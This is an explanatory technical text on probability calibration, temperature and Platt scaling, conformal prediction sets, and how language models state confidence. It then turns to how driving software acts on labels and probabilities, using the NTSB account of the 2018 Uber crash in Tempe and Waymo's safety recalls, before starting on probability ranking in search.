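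Later networks are not all overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer and three older image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, labelled 86.2% of the images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer labelled 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. This pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where ConvNeXt and the old ResNet were better calibrated than the Vision Transformer and its newer relative. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's age or accuracy whether its probabilities are too high or too low, and has to check them on the kind of images the tool will process.

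Whether underconfidence is preferable to overconfidence, as Hekler and colleagues suggest it may be in medicine, depends on the label. A car may brake needlessly if its model is underconfident when it labels a shape as debris, and too late if the model is underconfident when it labels a shape as a pedestrian.

### Repairing the probabilities

Developers can often correct the probabilities without retraining the network. They collect cases with known answers that they did not use in training (a calibration set) and use them to fit a function that converts the network's outputs into better probabilities.

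**Temperature scaling** divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax function. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. A value above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 spreads them out. With T = 2, the shape on the road has a 36% chance of being a bicycle, 29% a pedestrian, 22% debris and 13% a vehicle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy, because the order of the labels never changes. It can still change decisions. In this example, the probability of a vehicle rises from 6% to 13% and may now exceed a threshold.

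**Platt scaling** is for tools with two labels. It converts a raw score z into the probability 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)), where the developer fits both a and b. A raw score of 2 gives a probability of 88% without correction (a = 1, b = 0) and 50% if a is 0.5 and b is −1. Temperature scaling with two labels is the special case where b is zero. Adjusting b raises or lowers all the probabilities together, which helps if a tool overestimates how common the outcome is.

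**Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps to the calibration set without assuming a formula. Its only condition is that a higher output never gets a lower probability. Suppose that a tool gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 100 cases each, and that the outcome occurs in 10%, 30%, 25% and 60% of them. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their average. The corrected probabilities are 0.1, 0.275, 0.275 and 0.6. Merging removes an apparent reversal that may be due to chance, but the tool then no longer distinguishes between the two groups.

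For the overconfident ResNet, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.050. A more flexible version of temperature scaling, which had thousands of numbers to fit, increased the ECE to 0.255 because it fit chance patterns in the calibration set. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. For tools with two labels, Platt scaling was among the three best methods on average. Methods that sort cases into bins often reduced the ECE but worsened the Brier score, because they lost resolution. In the largest group of experiments, which used older kinds of models on tabular data, no method was consistently better than leaving the probabilities unchanged.

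These repairs cannot add resolution, because they only replace the tool's outputs with other numbers. Two cases with the same output before a repair still have the same output after it, so these repairs cannot turn tool A's constant 0.3 into tool B's forecasts.

Small calibration and test sets also limit what anyone can conclude. For their experiment on how people respond to displayed confidence, Cao and colleagues tried five ways to improve the calibration of their skin cancer network. On 50 test images, the expected calibration error was 0.11 originally, 0.05 after temperature scaling, 0.08 after Platt scaling and 0.10 after isotonic regression. The 50 images were spread over ten bins, so a few more or fewer images in one bin could change the ranking of the methods.

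### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction instead allows for the possibility that the network's probabilities are wrong. It uses a calibration set to work out which labels a prediction set must include to contain the correct label as often as stated. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes the common "split" version.

1. For each case in the calibration set, compute a score that is high when the network gave the true label a low probability. The simplest is 1 minus the probability of the true label.
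2. Sort the n scores. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the score in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the calibration set contains nine shapes with these scores: 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.37, 0.45, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.86. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the ninth score (0.9 × 10 = 9), which is 0.86. The new shape scores 0.54 for bicycle, 0.69 for pedestrian, 0.83 for debris and 0.94 for vehicle, so the set contains every label except vehicle. For 80% coverage, the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.71, and the set contains only bicycle and pedestrian.

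The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the ten shapes (nine old and one new) carries no information. The score of the new shape's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It exceeds all nine calibration scores with a probability of at most 10%, so the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the network's probabilities are poor, although the sets will then tend to be long. With eight calibration cases, the method could achieve 90% only by listing every label.

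The 90% describes the procedure, not the set for any one shape. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee holds on average over both the data used to build the sets and the new case. If 80% of a car's cases are easy daytime shapes with 95% coverage and the other 20% are night shapes with 70% coverage, the average coverage is 90%. Someone who takes 90% as the chance that the set for a night shape is right will be too confident. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that some applied papers make this mistake and call the sets "personalized".

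The stronger promise, at least 90% for each particular kind of input, is called conditional coverage. No method can guarantee it without assumptions about how the data arise. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls it essential to measure how close a method comes. Developers can ensure this coverage for groups they name in advance, such as night and day, but this requires more data.

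### Subgroups and changed conditions

Calibration is an average too, so a calibrated tool can be wrong for every group of cases that matters to a user. Suppose a car's model gives 1,000 shapes a 0.3 chance of being a person, and 300 of them are people. The reliability diagram would show a point on the diagonal. But if 500 of the shapes appeared in rain and 225 of those were people, then 45% of the shapes in rain were people, compared with 15% in dry weather. The same can happen with groups of defendants. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the probabilities to be right within every group on a long list, including overlaps such as "rain and night". According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, multicalibration needs too much data to be practical for many tasks with a moderately large number of labels.

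Such hidden errors become visible when the mix of cases changes. If the car moves to a city where it rains most days, the share of people among shapes given a probability of 0.3 rises towards 45%, and a tool that passed its test is no longer calibrated even on average.

A change in the base rate has the same effect. The tool from the night road example was right in 27% of its flags there and in 89% outside the theatre, so a probability of 0.27 that was calibrated on the road would be far too low outside the theatre. A developer can correct for this by multiplying the odds that a flagged shape is a person by the change in the odds for all shapes. The odds for all shapes were 20 to 980 on the night road and 300 to 700 outside the theatre, which is 21 times higher. The odds for a flagged shape on the road were 18 to 49, and multiplying them by 21 gives 7.7 to 1, or 89%. The correction assumes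 that the tool still flags 90% of people and 5% of everything else, which may not be true in a crowd, where people partly hide one another.

Stated probabilities are harder to correct when the images are worse. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation, to their test images at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images helped the newer models under mild corruption, but at the two most severe levels it raised the ECE of one of them, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 above its uncorrected value. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling left the ECE on satellite images with heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without it. The temperature was fitted on clear images, so it did not reflect how often the model would be wrong under cloud.

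Hekler and colleagues also found that the ECE of the newer models fell as the images became worse, and they describe these models as more robust. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had already attributed such results to two errors that cancel. Poor images tend to make models overconfident, which offsets the error in a model that starts out underconfident. In that study, once temperature scaling had removed the underconfidence, the calibration error of every model tested rose under changed conditions. Hekler and colleagues accept that the errors partly offset each other. Engineers usually can't rely on this offset because they don't know how bad the images will be.

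Prediction sets have the same weakness, because shapes seen on clear days are not exchangeable with a shape seen in fog. Some methods adjust the cut-off whenever recent sets have missed the true label too often, but they work only if the true labels soon become known.

### Confidence stated by language models

A language model computes a probability for each piece of text it generates. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that this may not be what users mean by uncertainty, since they want to know how likely the answer is to be correct. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally correct, for example, but the model divides its probability between them. Outsiders often can't see these probabilities anyway, so researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

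ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Some questions required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, or for the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, which a model could only guess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.141 when it used less computation for reasoning. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

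Five of the models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and giving 25% each time. This alone doesn't prove that they were miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model that was right half the time and always gave 50% would score 0.25. But a calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, and Flash-Lite's score was, so its probabilities were clearly wrong. Nearly all of them were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 82.7% correct answers, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score was the same as Claude's to three decimals, and the Brier score also rewards resolution, so it doesn't show which of the two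 was better calibrated.

Smaller models often do worse when simply asked for a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) give close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Large models aren't reliable on every task either. The ChatGPT model in Khaitan and colleagues' experiment was much more capable, but it gave an average probability of 62% and solved 10% of the problems. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on research problems, where a model has to predict the result of weeks of work. The experiment also included no probabilities below 50%, so it doesn't show whether the model can recognise a problem it is unlikely to solve.

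Models also use words such as "clearly" or "perhaps" to express how confident they are. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A separate language model rated how decisively each step was worded, from 0 to 1, and its ratings agreed well with people's. The table shows averages for two of the models on three sets of questions.

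| Questions | DeepSeek-R1-8B: accuracy / decisiveness | QwQ-32B: accuracy / decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.47 / 0.68 |
| HLE (expert questions from many fields) | 0.06 / 0.68 | 0.11 / 0.55 |

From the easiest set to the hardest, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 57 percentage points, but the decisiveness of its wording fell by only 15. QwQ's accuracy fell by 76 points and its decisiveness by 21. The wording became more cautious on harder questions, but far too little for a reader to tell that nine in ten answers were wrong. The gap between accuracy and decisiveness in a cell is not a calibration error, because decisiveness isn't a probability and it describes the reasoning steps rather than the final answer.

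Gani and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence. They found that training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match, and that prompts which help ordinary language models word their uncertainty better mostly didn't help reasoning models. The answer also depends on how one measures internal confidence. On the hardest questions, QwQ's average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from its internal states, 0.61 from the probabilities of its generated text, and 0.70 from how consistently it repeated the same step, all far above its accuracy of 0.11.

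## How does a driving system act on categories and probabilities?

A car's driving software works in stages. It detects an object, classifies it, tracks it over time, predicts where it will go, and chooses how the car should move. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined the car's software. Its public *Vehicle Automation Report* explains in detail how each stage worked.

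Uber's car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The software combined the sensor data and labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", the label for objects it couldn't identify. It also calculated each object's speed and heading from its successive positions.

To predict a path, the software assigned the object a goal based on its label. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was generally to continue along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to generate several possible paths, and updated them as new data arrived. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planning software changed the car's speed or steering.

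### Choosing among three actions

The two-action cost rule gives a single threshold, but a planner has more than two options, so it has to compare the expected cost of each, as in Elkan's general method. Let p be the probability that an object will cross the car's path, and suppose that the expected costs, in arbitrary units, are:

- continue: 1000p
- ease off: 1 + 100p
- brake hard: 20 + 10p

Continuing does no harm if the object stays where it is and 1,000 units of harm if it crosses. Easing off reduces the harm from a crossing to 100 units but always adds 1 unit for lost time. Hard braking reduces the harm from a crossing to 10 units but always adds 20, because it jolts the passengers and the car behind may not stop in time.

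Continuing and easing off have the same expected loss when 1000p = 1 + 100p, which gives p = 1/900, or about 0.001. Easing off and braking hard have the same expected loss when 1 + 100p = 20 + 10p, which gives p = 19/90, or about 0.21.

| p | Continue | Ease off | Brake hard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 20.0 | Continue |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 20.1 | Ease off |
| 0.1 | 100 | 11 | 21 | Ease off |
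| 0.3 | 300 | 31 | 23 | Brake hard |

Software that labels an object "not crossing" whenever p is below 0.5 would give that label to all four rows, although they require three different actions. Three labels with boundaries at 0.001 and 0.21 would work only while the penalties stay the same. If a lorry is following closely and the penalty for hard braking is 50 instead of 20, the upper boundary moves from 0.21 to 0.54. A planner that receives the probability can take the lorry into account.

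Some kinds of object are more likely to cross than others, so p depends on the object's category. To find p, the software can multiply the probability of each label by the chance that an object of that kind would cross, then add the results. The blurred shape on the night road had a 46% chance of being a bicycle, 31% a pedestrian, 17% debris and 6% a vehicle. Suppose 60% of pedestrians in such a place cross, along with 10% of bicycles, 5% of vehicles and no debris. Then p is 0.186 + 0.046 + 0.003 = 0.235, and the car should brake hard. A planner that received only the label "bicycle" would set p to 0.1 and ease off.

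That mistake matters little, because the two actions have similar expected costs at 0.235. But suppose the shape has a 60% chance of being debris and a 40% chance of being a pedestrian. Then p is 0.24, and braking hard has an expected cost of 22.4. A planner that received only the label "debris" would continue, at an expected cost of 240.

The low threshold also makes the probabilities hard to check. The planner should continue at a probability of 0.0005 and ease off at 0.002. Among 1,000 objects with a true probability of 0.002, an engineer would expect to see two crossings, and would see none about 14% of the time. An expected calibration error measured on a few thousand images gives almost no evidence about whether such small probabilities are right.

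### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 mph in autonomous mode, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
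|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
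| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

(The report's text gives "other" as the first label, but its table gives "vehicle".)

The car was roughly 110 metres away when its radar first detected her. A car braking from 45 mph within Uber's limits needed about 42 metres to stop, so the car could have stopped in time if the software had recognised the danger at any point until a little over two seconds before impact.

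The way the software used labels kept it from detecting the danger. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. At 2.6 seconds it had been tracking her for three seconds as she walked towards the car's lane, but the new label "bicycle" made it predict that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, it combined that movement with the wrong goal, travel along the left lane. It treated any object labelled "other" as static and ignored the object unless it was directly in the car's path.

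The software never labelled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. Even with the correct label, the software would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. But it could have predicted a path from her speed if it had kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

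Passing on probabilities instead of labels would have solved only part of this problem. The alternating labels suggest that the software gave the categories about equal probabilities. If so, a planner that received the probabilities would have received small changes, instead of a label that switched from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. But p also depends on the chance that each kind of object would cross. If the software sets that chance to zero for all three categories, p is zero no matter how the software divides the probability among them. The software also kept discarding her recorded positions, which were better evidence of where she was going than any of the labels.

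At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which it held back its planned braking so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it had added this delay because the software might make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that didn't exist.

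The worry about false positives was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed needless braking, but a car that often brakes hard needlessly will probably be hit more often. But the delay also carried a risk, since a car at 43 mph covers 19 metres in a second.

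After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake at full strength if doing so would only make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

The car was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Within that limit, immediate braking would have reduced the speed at impact to about 34 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have been about 23 mph. She might have survived the slower impact, but braking could have prevented the collision only with earlier recognition.

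### The operator and the later fixes

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that required hard braking. She was looking down towards her phone for much of the approach and looked up about one second before impact. The only alert in the NTSB's timeline came 0.2 seconds before impact, after the suppression had ended, so the software didn't warn her during the second in which she was supposed to take over. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Handing her the decision so late was of little use because she had almost no time to act.

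According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The report lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's impaired crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

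The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's command over the other's if both sent one.

Uber changed each of these features before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. Uber removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on a 45 mph road in another city.

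At the NTSB's request, Uber also ran the Tempe crash data through a September 2018 version of the software to estimate what the changes would have done. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman correctly 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that time. This is plausible, because at 88 metres the car had twice the distance it needed to stop. But Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted many of the changes, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a different pedestrian. The new version also contained other changes, so the test can't show how much each one helped.

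### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers without anyone in the driver's seat. It operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). When Waymo decides that its software has a safety defect, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars and can update their software remotely, so it has often fixed the defect before filing.

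| Filed | Vehicles | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck | Path prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Estimate of harm |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates and chains | Perception or choice of action |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on while school buses still displayed stop signals | Path prediction and choice of action |
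| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for a flooded road but drove in | Choice of action |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway work zones | Perception, choice of action or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Mainly perception |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after an officer had told it to stop | Memory |

The number of vehicles rises because the fleet has grown and each recall covers every driverless car with the affected software. It does not measure how serious the defects were. The last column is an interpretation of short descriptions, since Waymo left the cause field blank or unreported in the six filings up to the summer of 2026.

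The first recall concerned a tow truck in Phoenix that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo's software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it several minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Two human drivers might not have made the same mistake, but cars with identical software tend to repeat each other's errors, so an error that is rare for each car can happen several times in one place before anybody intervenes.

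The utility pole shows that good perception is not enough. A Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley in May 2024 when it hit the pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface
- the perception system had given the pole "a low damage score"
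- the pole was in the car's intended path
- nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the score presumably estimates how bad hitting an object would be, so that the car doesn't brake for a plastic bag. In the three-action example, a collision at full speed has a penalty of 1,000. If the software wrongly set this penalty at 0.5, continuing would have the lowest penalty even if p were 1, because easing off has a penalty of at least 1. More accurate probabilities can't correct such an error. Waymo updated both the software and the map, so the car no longer depended on the score alone.

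In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions with gates and chains to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded. Waymo reports 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury.

### School buses, floods and work zones

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software had a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. This feature had caused no such problem until August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes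 calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move.

A change to one stage had therefore exposed a bad rule in another. Waymo's repair made waiting for the bus a higher priority than keeping out of the way, and it reached all affected cars by 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But the repair does not seem to have been enough. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had released the fix.

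The flood recall is the clearest case of a driving system choosing a bad action. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

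Slowing down is often a sensible response to uncertainty, because it reduces the harm if the danger is real and does little harm if it isn't. But it doesn't help much if the car then drives into deep water. If slowing down reduces the cost of a bad outcome only from 1,000 to 900, and the costs of continuing and stopping stay as they were in the example, slowing down is the best action only when p is between 0.01 and about 0.02. Above that, the car should stop. The planner therefore needs estimates of how much each action would reduce the harm, as well as how likely the harm is. Waymo first kept its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, while it worked on a permanent fix.

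Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway work zones in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into a work zone. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is an error in perception, whereas recognising it but entering anyway to avoid something else is an error in weighing two dangers.

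Waymo stopped freeway driving and updated the software to address both problems. The new version also slowed the car when it detected a possible work zone, so the software no longer had to confirm the work zone before acting. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

### The freeway ban and the hidden officer

After the update, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None led to a collision or an injury. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall, adds that the cars had failed to identify lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The three incidents on 9 November happened after Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive, to keep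 them out of such lanes.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling their repeated entry into active work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto reports that the DMV cited three cars that entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Austin and Miami. It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. On 30 November 2026, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no permanent remedy and was keeping its taxis off freeways.

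Waymo filed the other November recall because of a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car recognised an officer's signal to stop, and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the software did not fully retain an instruction while the person who gave it was out of sight. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo began updating the software in mid-September, about four months after the crash. It completed the update on 6 November.

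As in Tempe, where the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed, the car had already collected the information it needed. Losing sight of an officer is hardly evidence that the officer has changed the signal. Suppose that officers change their signal every 20 seconds on average, and are equally likely to do so at any moment. After three seconds out of sight, the chance that the officer has not changed the signal is e^(−3/20), or 86%. Software that calculated this probability would wait, rather than respond only to what is visible and treat the instruction as if it had ended.

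Most of these failures involved more than a wrong category. With the pole, the flood and the officer's signal, the software detected what mattered and then made an error. The recalls show that a car can classify an object correctly and still act badly, but they aren't a random sample of a company's errors, so they don't reveal how common each type of mistake is.

### How safe are the cars overall?

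A list of failures doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. BGR reported in December 2025 that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries. Rivers notes that by September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

The closest thing to an outside check is a December 2024 study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. It compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims against human drivers, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo. Insurers have a financial interest in getting such estimates right, and Waymo doesn't control which claims people make. But Waymo employees co-wrote the study, which covers a period before the failures with school buses, floods and freeway lanes.

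Crash rates also leave out many of the failures described above, including the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November and the school bus violations in the recall, because none of them led to a collision. An average can also hide differences between settings, just as a tool can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated in the rain. Waymo could have a low crash rate over millions of miles, mostly on city streets, and still pose a high risk to workers in a closed freeway lane. The California DMV's decision to ban Waymo from freeways but not from city streets therefore makes sense.

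### Explicit objects or end-to-end driving?

Uber's software passed labelled objects from one stage to the next. An end-to-end system instead uses one neural network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data directly into a path for the car. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving. The network represents information as long lists of numbers that need not correspond to categories such as "bicycle". Tesla and the British company Wayve are prominent advocates of this approach.

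End-to-end systems still need to represent uncertainty. Suppose that half of the drivers in the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that learns to produce the average path would steer the car straight into the obstacle. Developers can avoid this by having the network assign probabilities to several possible paths. These probabilities describe what a driver might do rather than what an object is. The car then follows one of the paths.

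Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on driving software, defended the approach in October 2025, arguing that human judgements are very hard to write into code and that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. In one of his examples, a car has to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. Programmers would struggle to write a rule for every such choice, but a network can learn from what drivers do. A network trained as a whole can also learn which details of a scene matter for driving, while a fixed list of labels may omit them.

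In December 2025, Waymo argued for a system that developers can train end to end but that also describes the scene explicitly. The parts of its model exchange learned numbers, and the model also outputs objects, their properties and the layout of the road. Waymo argues that other software can use these outputs to check a planned path before the car follows it, and that they make it easier to simulate traffic and evaluate the system. Critics say that nobody can inspect an end-to-end network, and Tesla replies that such a network can also produce explicit outputs for engineers to examine. The two companies therefore disagree more about whether the car's safety should depend on these outputs than about whether they are useful.

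The Tempe crash supports the criticism of fixed labels. The software had evidence that something was moving towards the car's lane, but lost it because a rule discarded the object's earlier positions when its label changed. A network that learned from the whole sequence of sensor data would not have needed this rule. But Uber also fixed the fault without abandoning labels, by keeping the earlier positions. The crash is an argument against discarding information between stages, which a system with explicit objects can avoid.

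The recalls give some support to Waymo's view. Its engineers could trace a collision with a pole to a damage score that was too low, and the school bus violations to a prediction that the car was in the way. In an end-to-end network without such outputs, they might have found only that the car hit the pole. But the faults were harder to remove than to find, and incidents with school buses and freeway lanes recurred.

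The companies' safety records can't settle the question. BGR mentions 58 incident reports that led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driving technology, but most Teslas have a driver responsible for supervising the car, while Waymo's taxis have none. Tesla also relies on cameras, whereas Waymo adds lidar and radar. A difference in crash rates could come from any of these, or from the roads the cars drive on.

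The designs also differ in how engineers can change the penalties for errors. If a planner uses explicit penalties, engineers can raise the one for entering deep water and test the result. In a network that imitates drivers, the relative penalties are implicit in the recordings. Engineers have to add or emphasise examples of drivers who stopped at floods, retrain the network, and check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

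## How does a search engine use probabilities, and how do searchers rely on the result?

A car's planner has to choose one action immediately, but a search engine can offer several pages and let the searcher choose. Its main task is to rank the pages well. It also decides which pages to leave out and which advertisements to show, and these decisions require more from a model's output than ranking does.

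### Ranking by probability

The probability ranking principle is the rule that a search engine should list pages by the probability that each is useful to the searcher, starting with the highest. Robertson (1977), in *THE PROBABILITY RANKING PRINCIPLE IN IR*, showed that the rule is best under certain assumptions and fails without them. *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) names two of these assumptions, that a page's usefulness does not depend on the other pages and that the searcher goes through the results one by one from the top.

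Suppose that every searcher reads the first result and 60% go on to the second. Page P has a 0.5 probability of being useful and page Q has 0.3. The average number of useful pages that a searcher reads is:

- with P first: 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68
- with Q first: 1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60

In general, let v₁ be the share of searchers who read one position and v₂ the share who read the position below it. Putting page a above page b, instead of the other way round, changes the average by

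(v₁ − v₂) × (p_a − p_b).

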